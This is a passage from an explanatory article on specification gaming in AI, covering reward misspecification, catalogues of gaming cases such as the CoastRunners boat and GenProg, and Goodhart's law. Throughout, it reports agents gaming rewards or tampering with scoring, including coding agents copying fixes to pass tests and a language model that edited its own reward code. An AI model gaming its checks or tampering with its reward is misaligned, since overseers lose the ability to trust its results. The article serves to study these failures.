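# Specification gaming: the catalogues of cases, the study of misspecified rewards, and the design of training environments

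## Reward functions, proxies and what counts as specification gaming

Specification gaming is behaviour that satisfies a task's stated objective without achieving the outcome its designers wanted. The term is used in artificial intelligence, chiefly in reinforcement learning, in which a computer program learns by trial and error to earn as high a numerical score as it can. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020), an essay from the AI company DeepMind, compares it to a student who copies the right answers from someone else's homework and earns a good mark without learning the material. Researchers have recorded it in video games, simulated robots and language models that write software.

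### A boat race

In reinforcement learning, the program that learns is the agent, and whatever it acts on is the environment. Take CoastRunners, a computer game about racing boats. At each moment the agent receives an observation, such as the picture on the screen, and picks an action, such as steering left. The environment then returns a new observation and a single number, the reward. The rule by which the agent chooses actions from what it observes is its policy. One complete run of a policy in the environment is a rollout, or trajectory, and the rewards along it add up to the return:

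G = r₁ + r₂ + r₃ + … + r_T

Here r₁ is the first reward and r_T the last. Many methods shrink later rewards by a factor γ between 0 and 1, so that G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …. Earlier rewards then count for more than equal rewards later, and the sum stays finite even if the run never ends.

Training is the search for a policy whose return is high on average. The policy is usually a neural network, whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers called weights. At first the agent acts more or less at random. The training algorithm collects experience, identifies which actions tended to precede high returns, and changes the weights to make those actions more likely. It repeats this process, often millions of times. Nobody tells the agent which actions are right, so the designers' intentions can affect the policy only through the reward and the environment they set up.

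OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent trained to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners using Universe, OpenAI's software for measuring and training AI agents. Most human players see the aim of the game as finishing the course quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats. However, the game awards points for hitting targets along the route and does not directly reward progress around the course. OpenAI used the score as the reward, assuming that a high score would go together with finishing the race.

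Instead of finishing the race, the agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a wide circle and repeatedly knock over the same three targets, timing each lap to arrive just as they reappeared. It kept catching fire, crashed into other boats and drove the wrong way along the track, but its score was on average 20 percent higher than that of human players.

In an invented example, the course has 40 targets worth one point each and takes 100 seconds to complete, while a lap of the lagoon takes 5 seconds and hits 3 targets. In 100 seconds the circling boat completes 20 laps and collects 60 points, against 40 for a flawless race, and it can keep scoring after the race would have ended. The failure came from the reward and the environment together, so examining the scoring rule alone would not have revealed it. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of surprising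 results from machine learning, points out that with a slightly different layout of targets, or without the lagoon, the agent would probably never have learned to go in circles.

### Why designers use a proxy

The true reward measures what the designers want, and the proxy reward is the measure that training uses. In CoastRunners, the true reward would have been something like finishing position, but OpenAI used the game's existing score, which awarded points for targets. A reward for finishing position looks easy to write, but many tasks have no such easy fix.

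Sometimes the true goal is easy to check but almost never achieved. Dharna and colleagues give the example of NetHack, a dungeon game in which the player must retrieve an amulet from the bottom of a maze of monsters and traps and carry it back to the surface. A program can easily detect success, but a beginner never succeeds, so an agent rewarded only for success would get zero in every rollout, and the training algorithm would have no differences in reward to learn from. Developers therefore commonly train NetHack agents on the game score, which also rewards killing monsters, collecting gold and going deeper into the dungeon. In a NetHack competition at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2021, many high-scoring agents learned to stay in the early levels and kill monsters there, and made no progress towards the amulet.

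In other tasks the true goal is hard to write down. A company may want a chatbot to keep an appropriately polite tone, which most people can recognise but nobody has a formula for. OpenAI explained the boat's behaviour in similar terms: capturing exactly what one wants from an agent is often difficult or infeasible, so designers fall back on "imperfect but easily measured proxies". Often the proxy works well enough. The risk is Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, which holds that when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure.

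A proxy can differ from the true reward without doing any harm. If OpenAI had doubled the value of every target, all the returns would have changed and their order would have stayed the same. What matters is a difference that can change which policy comes out best, and this is what reward misspecification means here. Write J_proxy(π) for the average return of a policy π under the proxy reward, and J_true(π) for its average return under the true one. For the boat,

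J_proxy(circling) > J_proxy(racing), but J_true(circling) < J_true(racing).

Training compares policies by the first pair of numbers. It has no access to the second.

### What the definition covers

Krakovna and colleagues define specification gaming as behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. In one of their examples, a robot arm was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, and its reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face. The agent learned to flip the red block over, which raised the bottom face and earned the reward, instead of performing the fairly difficult manoeuvre of picking the block up and placing it on the blue one.

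In practice, behaviour must also be clearly a hack, and not merely a poor solution, to count as specification gaming. A boat that scrapes along the harbour wall, comes in last and scores badly does not meet this condition, unlike the boat in the lagoon, which has an excellent score. When a policy does badly by both the proxy and the true reward, the likely cause is too little training or a weak algorithm, and a better specification would not obviously help. The condition is a little vague, so some cases will need judgement, such as a boat that finishes the race but makes long detours for extra targets.

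Krakovna and colleagues also use "specification" broadly, to include the choice of training environment and any auxiliary rewards as well as the main reward function. They attribute gaming to faults in this specification, not in the learning algorithm. They add that gaming is even a good sign for a researcher who only wants to know whether an algorithm can maximise a given score, since the algorithm has found a new way to do so. The boat succeeded by that standard, but it failed if the goal was to win the race.

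Machine-learning papers more often use the term reward hacking. Dharna and colleagues treat the two terms as synonyms, while *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) uses specification gaming for the general failure and reward hacking for exploitation of the reward signal or of the mechanism that evaluates the agent, such as a set of software tests. The second usage is more helpful because an objective need not be a reward. A language model can also game a written instruction, for example. Reward hacking is then specification gaming in which the specification is a reward or a score.

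### Telling it apart from similar failures

Reward tampering is the concept closest to specification gaming. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) define it as an agent's inappropriate influence on the process that produces its reward, and they explicitly exclude the gaming of a reward function. An agent tampers if it changes how the reward is computed or corrupts the information used to compute it. In their running example, an agent pushes rocks and diamonds around a small grid and earns the number of diamonds in a goal area minus the number of rocks. It would be tampering if it rewrote the counting program so that rocks also earned reward. In CoastRunners, the scoring code ran exactly as its programmers wrote it, so the boat was gaming the reward function. Krakovna and colleagues draw the boundary differently and list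 tampering among the problems that a solution to specification gaming would have to overcome.

Goal misgeneralisation can look like specification gaming, but it has a different cause. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on CoinRun, a game in which a character starts at the left of a level and must get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. The agent received a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and 0 for everything else, which matched what the designers wanted. During training, the coin was always at the far right end of the level. When the researchers then placed it at random, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end, still avoiding the obstacles skilfully. It had learned to go right, which had always led to the coin during training and was apparently easier to learn than going to the coin itself.

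*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in a certain order, with positive reward for a correct sphere and negative reward for a wrong one. During training, an expert bot that knew the order was present, and the agent learned to follow it. The researchers then replaced the expert with an "anti-expert" that visited the spheres in a wrong order. The agent followed this bot too and accumulated negative reward, even though it could observe its past rewards. In a separate trial, they turned the agent's view upside down, and it got stuck near the top of the map. Shah and colleagues do not count that as goal misgeneralisation, because the agent no longer did anything competent. Competently pursuing the wrong goal also earned less reward than incompetence typically would, since an agent that does nothing or moves at random in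 this environment usually ends with a reward of 0 or 1.

Scoring the bad behaviour with the training reward distinguishes goal misgeneralisation from specification gaming. The boat's circling in CoastRunners scores very well, whereas running past the coin in CoinRun scores nothing and following the anti-expert scores below zero. The remedies also differ. CoastRunners needed a different reward or a different lagoon, but CoinRun's reward could stay as it was, because Langosco and colleagues found that agents went for the coin far more reliably when just 2 percent of the training levels had it in a random place. The line between the two failures is sharp only if "correct specification" means a correct reward. Krakovna and colleagues use "specification" so broadly that a training set with every coin in the same spot could fairly be called a flawed specification too.

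Saying that a model pursues a goal need not imply that it has an inner life. Shah and colleagues attribute a goal to a model when its behaviour can be viewed as solving some task well, whether or not anything inside the model represents that task. Undesired goals can also arise outside reinforcement learning. *How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards* (Shah, Krakovna and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of Gopher, a language model whose prompt contained ten worked problems, each of which required it to ask for the values of two unknown variables. When given a sum with no unknowns, Gopher still asked a question first, such as "What's 6?"

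A software bug leads to specification gaming if the policy earns its reward by exploiting the bug. If a programming error fed an agent its screen upside down, the agent would do badly and gain nothing from the error, so this would not be gaming. Krakovna and colleagues describe a case that does qualify, in which a simulated robot that was meant to learn to walk instead hooked its legs together and slid along the ground, which the simulator's faulty physics allowed. They argue that the deeper problem in such cases is a wrong assumption about the environment, which can also occur outside simulators. For example, someone who builds a system to optimise road traffic may assume, without thinking about it, that the routing infrastructure has no security holes.

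An unexpected solution may also be a good one. In 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo played the champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go, and its 37th move in the second game was a "shoulder hit" on the fifth line of the board. Players learn as children to make this move only on the third or fourth line. In an interview that Dharna and colleagues reproduce, David Silver of DeepMind recalls that Go players thought the operator might have made a mistake. The move helped AlphaGo win the game, and players have since adopted the idea. A solution like this is acceptable if the designers, once they understand how the agent earned its reward, would still accept the result as what they wanted. Move 37 meets this test because AlphaGo's designers wanted it to win at Go, and it won. Krakovna and colleagues acknowledge that the test rests on human judgement. They place Move 37 and the flipped Lego block at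 two ends of a spectrum and say they have no objective way to divide it.

### How a language-model agent earns its reward

The same terms apply to language models, the networks behind chatbots and coding assistants. Developers first train these models on large amounts of text, then train them further on tasks by reinforcement learning. Barber and Denain describe the usual setup in a study for the research group Epoch AI, based on interviews and written answers from 18 people in the industry. The model receives a task as a written prompt, along with tools for running code, searching documents or clicking buttons. It works inside a sandbox, an isolated computer environment with its own files and programs. A verifier then scores the finished attempt. The verifier may be an ordinary program or another language model that grades the work against a list of criteria. The training algorithm adjusts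 the model's weights so that the strategies behind high-scoring attempts become more common. In a typical coding task, the sandbox holds a software project with a bug, the prompt asks for a repair, and the verifier runs a set of tests and gives a reward if they pass.

The proxy here is passing tests, and what the developers want is a properly repaired program. One of the people Barber and Denain interviewed said that "high reward must mean the task was actually solved". Another described one way this can fail. A software project often keeps a record of every version of its code, and if the developers forget to remove the later versions from the sandbox, the model can look up the finished repair and copy it. The tests then pass, and the verifier gives the same full reward it would give a model that had found the bug itself.

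## The catalogues of cases and how far they can be trusted

Most people who know about the CoastRunners boat or the flipped Lego block learned about them from one of several lists of similar cases. AI researchers often cite these lists as evidence that misspecified rewards are a serious problem. How well the lists support that claim depends on where their compilers found the cases and which ones they left out.

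### How the lists came about

Many of the stories come from digital evolution, in which a researcher scores a population of candidate programs or designs with a formula called a fitness function, copies the high scorers with small random changes, and repeats this over many generations. The fitness function plays the same role as the reward in reinforcement learning and can be gamed in the same way. For *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018) sent a call for stories to the field's mailing lists, received 90 submissions and published 32 anecdotes. They made the contributors co-authors, so the people who ran the experiments vouch for the accounts. Only two of the collection's four groups, those on badly chosen fitness functions and exploited bugs, cover gaming. The other two cover legitimate solutions that beat expectations and resemblances to living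 organisms.

Some other lists began in essays on related subjects. Irpan (2018), a researcher at Google Brain, gathered a few cases in an essay on why deep reinforcement learning, which uses large neural networks, so often fails. Gwern Branwen's *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* debunks a famous story about AI and then lists many alternatives. The list also includes animals. For example, dolphins that were rewarded for finding rubbish and dead seagulls in their tank learned to make rubbish and hunt live seagulls. Catherine Olsson, another contributor, also had a list.

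Victoria Krakovna of DeepMind merged these lists into a public spreadsheet in April 2018. It began with 30 examples, and readers added 20 more through an online form. By April 2020, Krakovna and colleagues counted around 60. A copy saved in April 2024, *Specification Gaming Examples*, has 62 entries. Only one dates from after 2019. It describes a simulated running robot from 2021 whose reward for forward speed led it to spin until the simulator's numbers overflowed. Only one entry concerns a language model, a text generator from 2019. Newer cases appear in other sources, such as the 2026 collection by Dharna and colleagues.

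Krakovna edits the summaries and judges which submissions are specification gaming and which are merely surprising. Lehman and colleagues describe a six-legged robot that had to walk without its feet ever touching the ground, so it flipped over and walked on its elbows. The spreadsheet leaves out this robot but includes an evolved circuit that was meant to produce a regular oscillation, because the circuit turned out to be a radio picking up signals from nearby computers. Gwern questions how to classify the circuit, since it did its assigned job.

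The lists also overlap a great deal. Of the 62 entries, 14 come through Lehman and colleagues and another 10 credit Gwern, alone or with others. A story that appears in three lists is therefore usually one piece of evidence.

### Eight cases and where they come from

Popov and colleagues (2017), in *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, trained a simulated robot arm to pick up one Lego brick and stack it on another. As in NetHack, success by chance was so rare that a reward for the finished task alone produced no learning. They added smaller rewards for intermediate steps, including 0.25 for a grasp, compared with 1 for a finished stack. The reward program counted the brick as grasped when it was at least 3 cm above the table, on the assumption that a brick could be that high only if the arm was holding it. But one version of the program measured the height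 of the wrong point on the brick. Irpan identifies that point as the brick's bottom face, which is why flipping the brick earned the grasping reward.

The retellings explain the mechanism correctly but leave out its context. Krakovna and colleagues present the flip as what the agent did instead of stacking. In the original paper, the flip is one of several failures that occurred while the researchers were still designing the reward. The researchers later trained policies that stacked the bricks in 95.5 percent of 1,000 trials from random starting positions.

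The example of the hand that only appeared to grasp comes from work on learning a reward from people. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed evaluators pairs of video clips, each one to two seconds long, and asked which showed the better behaviour. A neural network learned to predict their answers, and the agent trained on those predictions as its reward. The spreadsheet cites this paper for the hand but links to OpenAI's announcement of the method, *Learning from human preferences* (2017). According to the announcement, a robot that was supposed to grasp objects instead placed its hand between the object and the camera, which looked like a grasp on a flat screen. The researchers added thick white lines to the scene so that evaluators could judge depth, which fixed the problem in this task.

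The spreadsheet's description, in which the hand "pretends" to grasp the object to trick the evaluator, suggests more than the evidence supports. Evaluators would have preferred clips that looked like a grasp, and training would then have reinforced whatever movements produced them, even if the policy represented nothing about a human observer. OpenAI gives no figure for how often the behaviour appeared.

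The remaining six cases come from digital evolution. In 1994 Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures made of connected blocks, with small neural networks driving the joints. A creature's fitness on land was its average ground speed over ten simulated seconds. Sims hoped to see limbs or snake-like movements, but the creatures grew tall and rigid and gained speed by falling over, and some somersaulted to keep going. Sims then gave each creature time to collapse before scoring began. Lehman and colleagues, including Sims, give the full story. Sims only advises that it may be necessary to stop creatures from gaining speed "by simply falling over" in the passage Gwern quotes from his 1994 paper.

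Peter Krcah later bred creatures to jump, and first scored them by the highest point their centre of gravity reached. Most runs produced real jumpers, about 15 cm tall, that rose about 7 cm off the ground, but occasionally the result was a tall tower that scored well by standing still. Krcah therefore switched to measuring how high the block that started lowest rose. Some creatures now scored nearly ten times better. When he watched them, he saw a long thin pole with a few heavy blocks on top kick its foot off the ground and fall head first, which swung the foot high into the air.

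GenProg is a program that repairs faulty software by evolution. Users supply a set of tests, and versions of the software that pass more tests leave more offspring. In one project, the tests compared each version's output with the correct output, stored in text files. After several generations many versions suddenly had perfect scores, but the researchers inspected the code and found it was still broken. One version had deleted the files of correct output when it ran. The scoring program gave full marks whenever the files were missing, so every other version got full marks too. On another occasion GenProg got a faulty sorting program to pass its tests by making it always return an empty list, which contains nothing out of order.

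The spreadsheet's summary differs on an important detail. In it, GenProg learns to delete the files and output nothing. The spreadsheet cites Westley Weimer, who is also a co-author of the paper by Lehman and colleagues. According to that paper, only one version had to delete the files for the others to get perfect scores without learning anything. By Everitt and colleagues' definition, this is reward tampering, because the deletion corrupted the information that the score depended on.

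In Charles Ofria's case, programs copied themselves and competed for computer time. He wanted to study how they withstand harmful mutations, so he needed to keep them from evolving to copy faster. He paused the system after every mutation, measured the mutant's copying rate in a separate test environment, and deleted any mutant that was faster than its parent. Copying rates held steady for a while, then began to rise. Ofria found that the test environment always supplied the same inputs, and that the programs had evolved to stop copying when they received those inputs. He then varied the inputs to match the normal environment. The programs evolved to only sometimes do the tasks that sped up their copying, so a program that did a task half the time had an even chance of passing the test. Finally, he tracked copying rates down each line of descent in the normal environment and removed any program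 that copied faster than its ancestors.

Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune ran an experiment in which neural networks had to learn during their lifetimes which objects were food and which were poison. The best networks had almost no internal connections and ignored most of their sensor input. The researchers had presented food and poison in strict alternation, so a network could succeed by doing the opposite of whatever had last earned a reward. Putting the objects in random order solved the problem.

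In 1997 Robert Feldt tried to evolve a controller for the cable that brings aircraft to a stop when they land on a carrier. He expected it to take many generations, but nearly perfect solutions appeared almost at once, even for heavy bombers. He could find no bug in the evolutionary algorithm, so he suspected the simulator. The controllers were applying forces so large that the number overflowed and the simulator recorded it as zero. The controllers got a perfect score because zero force meant no stress on the plane or the pilot.

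For each of these six stories, someone who ran the experiment co-wrote the paper by Lehman and colleagues. The stories are therefore unlikely to be made up, although Sims was recalling work more than twenty years old.

### The argument from fifty loopholes

Krakovna uses the list mainly to answer a common reaction to single cases, which is that the designers should just close the loophole. Any one loophole looks obvious once somebody has pointed it out, but it is hard to believe that anyone would have foreseen fifty of them. She concludes that closing loopholes one at a time does not scale and that the problem needs general solutions.

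Psychology gives some support to the first part of this argument. Lehman and colleagues warn about hindsight bias, the tendency to overestimate how predictable an event was after learning that it happened. Gwern makes a related point that designers never consider some solutions because common sense rules them out. An optimisation process has no common sense to exclude them. For instance, one optimised lens system met every formal requirement but included a lens more than 20 metres thick.

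The second part is weaker, because the fifty loopholes come from roughly fifty different projects and the researchers usually closed the ones they found. Lehman and colleagues report that in every GenProg case, changing the fitness function or forbidding certain behaviour eventually produced properly repaired programs. A sceptic could fairly read the list as a record of fifty bugs that people found and fixed.

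Single projects in which one patch led to another loophole are better evidence that patching can fail to scale. Krcah's second measure of jumping failed as his first had, and Ofria needed three attempts. William Punch and a group of physicists used an evolutionary algorithm to search for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, with a well-tested physical model as the fitness function. The first solution put all the atoms at the same point in space. The physicists patched the model, but the next results broke a different law of physics. They then ended the collaboration.

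These sequences show that a designer who has fixed one loophole should expect others, but not how many rounds of fixing a typical task needs. Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune needed only one round. In all these projects, mistakes did little harm, because a failed run only used up some computer time and the researchers could start again. Lehman and colleagues advise practitioners to look at each design decision as an opponent would and to check the resulting behaviour regularly. They add that careful supervision matters most where safety is at stake.

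Specialists may already know that a misspecified reward produces strange behaviour. Irpan recalls being annoyed when OpenAI published the boat race, because he thought the point was "blindingly obvious". He changed his mind about the post when he needed an illustration for his own essay and found nothing more compelling. Lehman and colleagues likewise say that such surprises are common knowledge among experienced researchers in their field, though almost absent from its papers. This suggests that the lists are most useful to newcomers and outsiders, who have not yet seen such behaviour themselves.

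### What the lists cannot measure

Nobody knows how many training projects the cases came from, so the lists can't show how often gaming occurs. If the spreadsheet's 62 entries were the only cases in 1,000 projects, gaming would have occurred in about 6 percent of them. If they were the only cases in 100,000 projects, the rate would be about 0.06 percent.

Estimates from experience do not settle how common reward hacking is. Irpan calls it "the exception" and considers poor local optima much more common. A local optimum is a policy that small changes only make worse, although a very different policy would earn more. His example is a simulated two-legged robot, HalfCheetah, that learned to move forward while lying on its back. He guesses that it first found that falling forward earned more than standing still, and then that a backflip earned slightly more. After that, he thinks, wriggling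 along on its back was easier to learn than getting up and running. Proper running would have scored higher, so the fault lay in the training, even though the behaviour looks like gaming. Irpan also trained ten agents to balance a pendulum, using a carefully designed reward and changing only the random seed, and three failed.

Lehman and colleagues, by contrast, think digital evolution probably surprises people most often because researchers selected for something other than what they meant to. The two judgements are compatible, since Irpan is talking about all failures in deep reinforcement learning and Lehman and colleagues about surprises in digital evolution, but neither is based on a count. Lehman and colleagues suggest surveying researchers about how often their results surprise them. This would be a start, although the answers would still depend on what people remember and choose to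 report.

The way cases reach a list also favours striking ones. Lehman and colleagues asked for surprising stories and then chose what they call a "greatest hits" collection. Popov and colleagues' Lego paper mentions two failures besides the flip, but only the flip is in the spreadsheet. In one of the other two, the arm gripped the brick in a way that made stacking impossible. In the second, the agent kept holding the brick and never stacked it, because letting go would end the grasping reward before the stacking reward arrived. This second failure is arguably a more instructive example of a badly designed reward than the flip. The spreadsheet lists only failures, so it also omits the 95.5 percent success rate of a reward that worked.

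Selection can also make gaming look rarer than it is. Lehman and colleagues point out that researchers normally publish their final, successful experiments as if they had run no others, so many cases of gaming disappear when somebody fixes the reward and moves on. A case can enter a list only if somebody noticed it. Krcah, Feldt and the GenProg researchers all became suspicious because the scores were too good or improved too quickly. A policy that exploited a flaw for a modest, believable gain might well have passed for an ordinary success. The lists may therefore overstate or understate how often rewards fail, and readers cannot tell which from the lists alone.

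This matters little if the claim is only that such failures happen, because one well-documented case is enough to show that competent researchers can write a reward that looks sensible and get absurd behavior. Claims about how often this happens, or whether it is becoming more common, require experiments that also record the successes.

### Stories that have lost their source

For decades, lecturers and writers have told a story about a neural network that the US Army trained to find tanks in photographs. In the story, the network seemed to work perfectly until somebody realised that the tank pictures showed cloudy days and the others sunny ones, so it had learned to recognise the weather. The story concerns biased data rather than a misspecified reward, but people tell it to make a similar point about machines learning the wrong thing.

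Gwern collected versions of the tank story going back to 1992 and concluded that it probably never happened. The versions disagree about the decade, the country, whose tanks they were, whether the telltale feature was clouds, shadows or film development, and how anyone found out. None leads back to an original report. The story probably began with a talk in the early 1960s about a network that detected tanks. Edward Fredkin, a computer scientist in the audience, remarked that the network might have learned only to tell bright pictures from dim ones. Nobody seems to have confirmed this. The Army then classified the research, which may explain why the researchers never publicly answered the rumour, and over the years people came to repeat the possible flaw as fact.

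Newer stories change in the same way. In one popular account, a network told wolves from dogs by the snow in the background. Gwern traces this story to a 2016 study in which researchers trained the bad network on purpose, to see whether people would spot the problem when given an explanation of its decisions.

The AI Incident Database, a public archive meant to record real problems involving AI systems, includes the tank story as Incident 29, even though the story is a legend. Readers can find the correction in Gwern's essay, which is listed as Report 422 under the same incident.

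Gwern rejects the defense that the tank story is a useful parable, partly because researchers who build diagnostic tools need real failures to test them on, and real ones exist. Thomas Dietterich, a computer scientist, reports that his project photographed 54 classes of insects in alcohol, one class at a time. Different bubbles formed on different days, and the network learned to classify the pictures by the bubbles instead of the insects. His team discovered this by mapping which parts of each picture influenced the network's answer.

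Krakovna's spreadsheet guards against legends by giving each case's original source and the person who supplied it in separate columns, usually with links, so readers can catch discrepancies like the one in the GenProg entry. The April 2024 copy also leaves out four of the least traceable stories in circulation. Irpan reports three of them, which he heard from other researchers and labels as secondhand. In one, a simulated robot hand earned reward for driving in a nail and punched it in without using the hammer. When the researcher added a reward for picking up the hammer, the hand picked it up and threw it at the nail. Gwern's list includes all three, along with the fourth story, about a Mars mission plan that saved supplies by killing two thirds of the crew, which Gwern credits only to a username.

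Some entries, however, link to informal sources. The source for a robot vacuum cleaner that learned to drive backwards, because it had no bumper sensors at the back, is a tweet. The source for an image classifier that worked out the labels from the files' locations on a hard drive is a comment in an online forum. The spreadsheet occasionally includes a note of doubt. One entry describes an agent that made a key reappear in the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* by exploiting a flaw in the emulator, with a note that this may be an intentional feature of the game.

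## Where the fault lies and what the cases share

A designer who discovers that an agent has gamed its reward has to work out what to repair. Sometimes the reward formula is wrong. In other cases the formula is sensible, and the fault is in the program that computes it, the simulated world, the sensor or the human judgements it relies on.

### Locating the fault

The fault in the CoastRunners score was in its design, since the code awarded points exactly as its programmers intended. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) rebuilt the boat race as a gridworld, a small board on which an agent moves one cell at a time. The agent earns 3 points whenever it enters an arrow tile in the clockwise direction. A second score, the performance function, is hidden from the agent and measures what the researchers want, which is clockwise movement around the track minus anticlockwise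 movement. An agent that steps onto an arrow tile, back off it and on again earns as much reward as one that goes round the track, but its performance stays at zero. Leike and colleagues trained two standard reinforcement-learning algorithms, A2C and Rainbow, for a million steps each, and both learned to step back and forth in this way.

The best-known case of a software bug is in Qbert, an Atari game in which the player jumps between platforms and avoids enemies. In *Back to Basics*, Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018) trained neural networks to play it with an evolution strategy. In each round, their program made 798 randomly altered copies of a network, let each copy play one game, and combined the best 50 into the next network. One of the resulting policies completed the first level and then jumped around seemingly at random. For reasons the researchers did not know, the platforms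 started to blink, the game did not advance to the second level, and the policy collected close to a million points before time ran out.

A bug can also be in the simulated world while the scoring works as written. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, trained agents to fly a plane in the Atari game Riverraid, rewarding them for surviving as long as possible while shooting as little as possible. Some agents found a bug that stopped the plane at the start of the level while the rest of the simulation kept running. The reward program correctly recorded that the plane survived and did not shoot.

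In another of Leike and colleagues' gridworlds, the fault lies in the sensor. The agent is supposed to water tomato plants by walking over them, and each plant has a 3 percent chance of drying out at every step. The reward is the number of plants that look watered to the agent, while the performance function counts the plants that are watered. When the agent enters a cell containing a bucket, it in effect puts the bucket over its head, and all the plants look watered even if they are dry. Both algorithms learned to use the bucket and neglect the plants. No formula based only on how the plants look could have prevented this, because dry and watered plants look the same from inside the bucket.

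The last group of faults occurs when a program learns the reward from people. Christiano and colleagues tested what happens when all the comparisons between video clips come from the start of training. A computer made the comparisons and always preferred the clip with the higher game score, so none of the answers were mistaken. The learned reward still captured only part of the true one. In Pong, a simple version of table tennis, some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, and played extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence. Christiano and colleagues attribute this to the policy changing during training and so visiting different situations from those in the early clips.

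Ibarz and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, found the same weakness in harder games. For each of nine games, they froze the learned reward from their most successful run and used it to train a new agent from scratch. The new agent did not do significantly better in any game than one whose reward model kept learning alongside it, even though a finished reward model ought to make learning easier. It did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where the predicted reward rose during training while the real game score collapsed. Part of the problem was that the models were less accurate over short stretches of play than over long ones, and in some games an agent could exploit rewards that came at slightly the wrong moment.

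When labelling continued throughout training, clips of the new exploit were soon compared with other clips and rated worse. Ibarz and colleagues saw temporary drops in performance in this setting but no lasting reward hacking.

Fresh labels help less if they express the wrong preference. In Pong and Breakout, the human labellers in the same study cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the agent sometimes benefited from dropping the ball to get an easy hit after the restart. In Montezuma's Revenge, the game's score does not penalise death, but the labellers marked down clips in which the character died, and the policy became passive.

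### Gaming the design and tampering with the implementation

Krakovna divides such cases into two kinds. An agent games its reward if the reward's design is wrong. It tampers with its reward if the design is sound but the implementation has a flaw, or is somewhere in the environment where the agent can interfere with it. On this view, the CoastRunners boat games its reward and the Qbert policy tampers with its reward.

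Everitt and colleagues, by contrast, count an agent as tampering only if it interferes with the process that produces its reward. One of their examples is a real bug in some versions of Super Mario that lets a player run arbitrary code by making a particular series of moves. A capable agent could in principle use the bug to set its own score, which would be tampering under either definition.

Other cases show that the two definitions differ. In the Lego experiment, the reward program measured the wrong point on the brick. The arm flipped the brick without interfering with the program, which measured the brick's position as written. Krakovna and colleagues discuss the flip as a failure to specify the desired outcome, yet Krakovna's distinction would seem to make it a case of tampering, because measuring the wrong point is an implementation error.

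Qbert is also hard to classify, because nobody has explained the bug. If the jumping corrupted the part of the game's memory that holds the score, the policy tampered by Everitt and colleagues' definition. If the game instead has a badly programmed state that keeps awarding points, the policy gamed a faulty score. Krakovna and colleagues' 2020 essay avoids this question by treating simulator bugs and tampering as separate problems.

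Whether the tomato gridworld is a case of tampering or gaming depends on how one describes the design. If the designers specified a reward for watered tomatoes, the bucket corrupts the information that the reward function needs, and using it is tampering. If they specified a reward for tomatoes that look watered, the agent is gaming a bad design. Leike and colleagues call it "reward gaming", while Everitt and colleagues' category of corrupted inputs also covers it. The robot hand that hovered between the camera and the object is similar. It gave the human evaluators a misleading view, but through an ordinary movement that the task allowed.

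These borderline cases suggest that the distinction is more useful for choosing repairs than for sorting behaviour. If a better formula, computed from the same information, would remove the problem, the design was at fault. If the agent could defeat any such formula by the same trick, the designers need to protect the scoring process or find another source of information. By this test, the boat race needs a new formula, and the tomato garden needs a sensor that the bucket can't cover.

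The distinction also limits what a safety result can guarantee. Everitt and colleagues describe ways to build agents that have no incentive to tamper, however capable they become. Such an agent could still circle the lagoon in CoastRunners, because that is not tampering.

A few years ago Krakovna knew of no real case in which an agent had taken control of its own reward channel, although the GenProg program that deleted the files of correct answers came close. Anthropic's *Sycophancy to subterfuge* (2024) reports a clear case from an artificial experiment. Anthropic trained a language model on tasks that rewarded increasingly serious cheating, starting with flattery, and then gave it access to a copy of its own training code. The model changed its reward in 45 of 32,768 trials. A model without the training in cheating never tried to do so in 100,000 trials. Anthropic counts reward tampering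 as an especially worrying form of specification gaming.

### Four variants of Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law offers another way to compare the cases, based on how a measure diverges from the goal. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four variants, called regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

Regressional Goodhart occurs because selecting for an imperfect measure also selects for its errors. In the simplest model,

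M = G + random error.

Suppose G and the error are independent and normally distributed, each with mean 0 and the same spread. A candidate with a measured score of 4 then has an expected true value of only 2, but it is still a better choice than a candidate with a score of 2, whose expected true value is 1. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, give the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. They consider this the easiest variant to handle, because a selector who knows how large the errors tend to be can correct for them.

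In extremal Goodhart, selection pushes the measure into a range where its old relationship with the goal no longer holds. This can happen because someone fitted a simple rule to a limited set of observations. It can also happen because the relationship itself changes beyond some point a, as in Manheim and Garrabrant's model:

G = M + x if M ≤ a, and G = M + y if M > a.

Their example is an instrument that reads too low when the wind exceeds the speed it was built for. The boat race is another example. A boat that only races can't score more than 40 on the invented course with 40 targets, so a score of 60 must come from something other than racing. A designer who had only watched boats race would have no data on what scores above 40 mean. The frozen reward models in Hero and Private Eye failed similarly, because they had learned a relationship from earlier agents' play and the new agents moved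 outside the range of that play. Demski and Garrabrant regard extremal Goodhart as particularly worrying because behaviour can change sharply with little or no warning.

Causal Goodhart results from intervening on the measure or on something connected to it. In one form, metric manipulation, the intervention changes M but not G. For example, a teacher can alter pupils' marks without the pupils learning anything. Similarly, the bucket over the agent's head changes the tomato count without watering any tomatoes.

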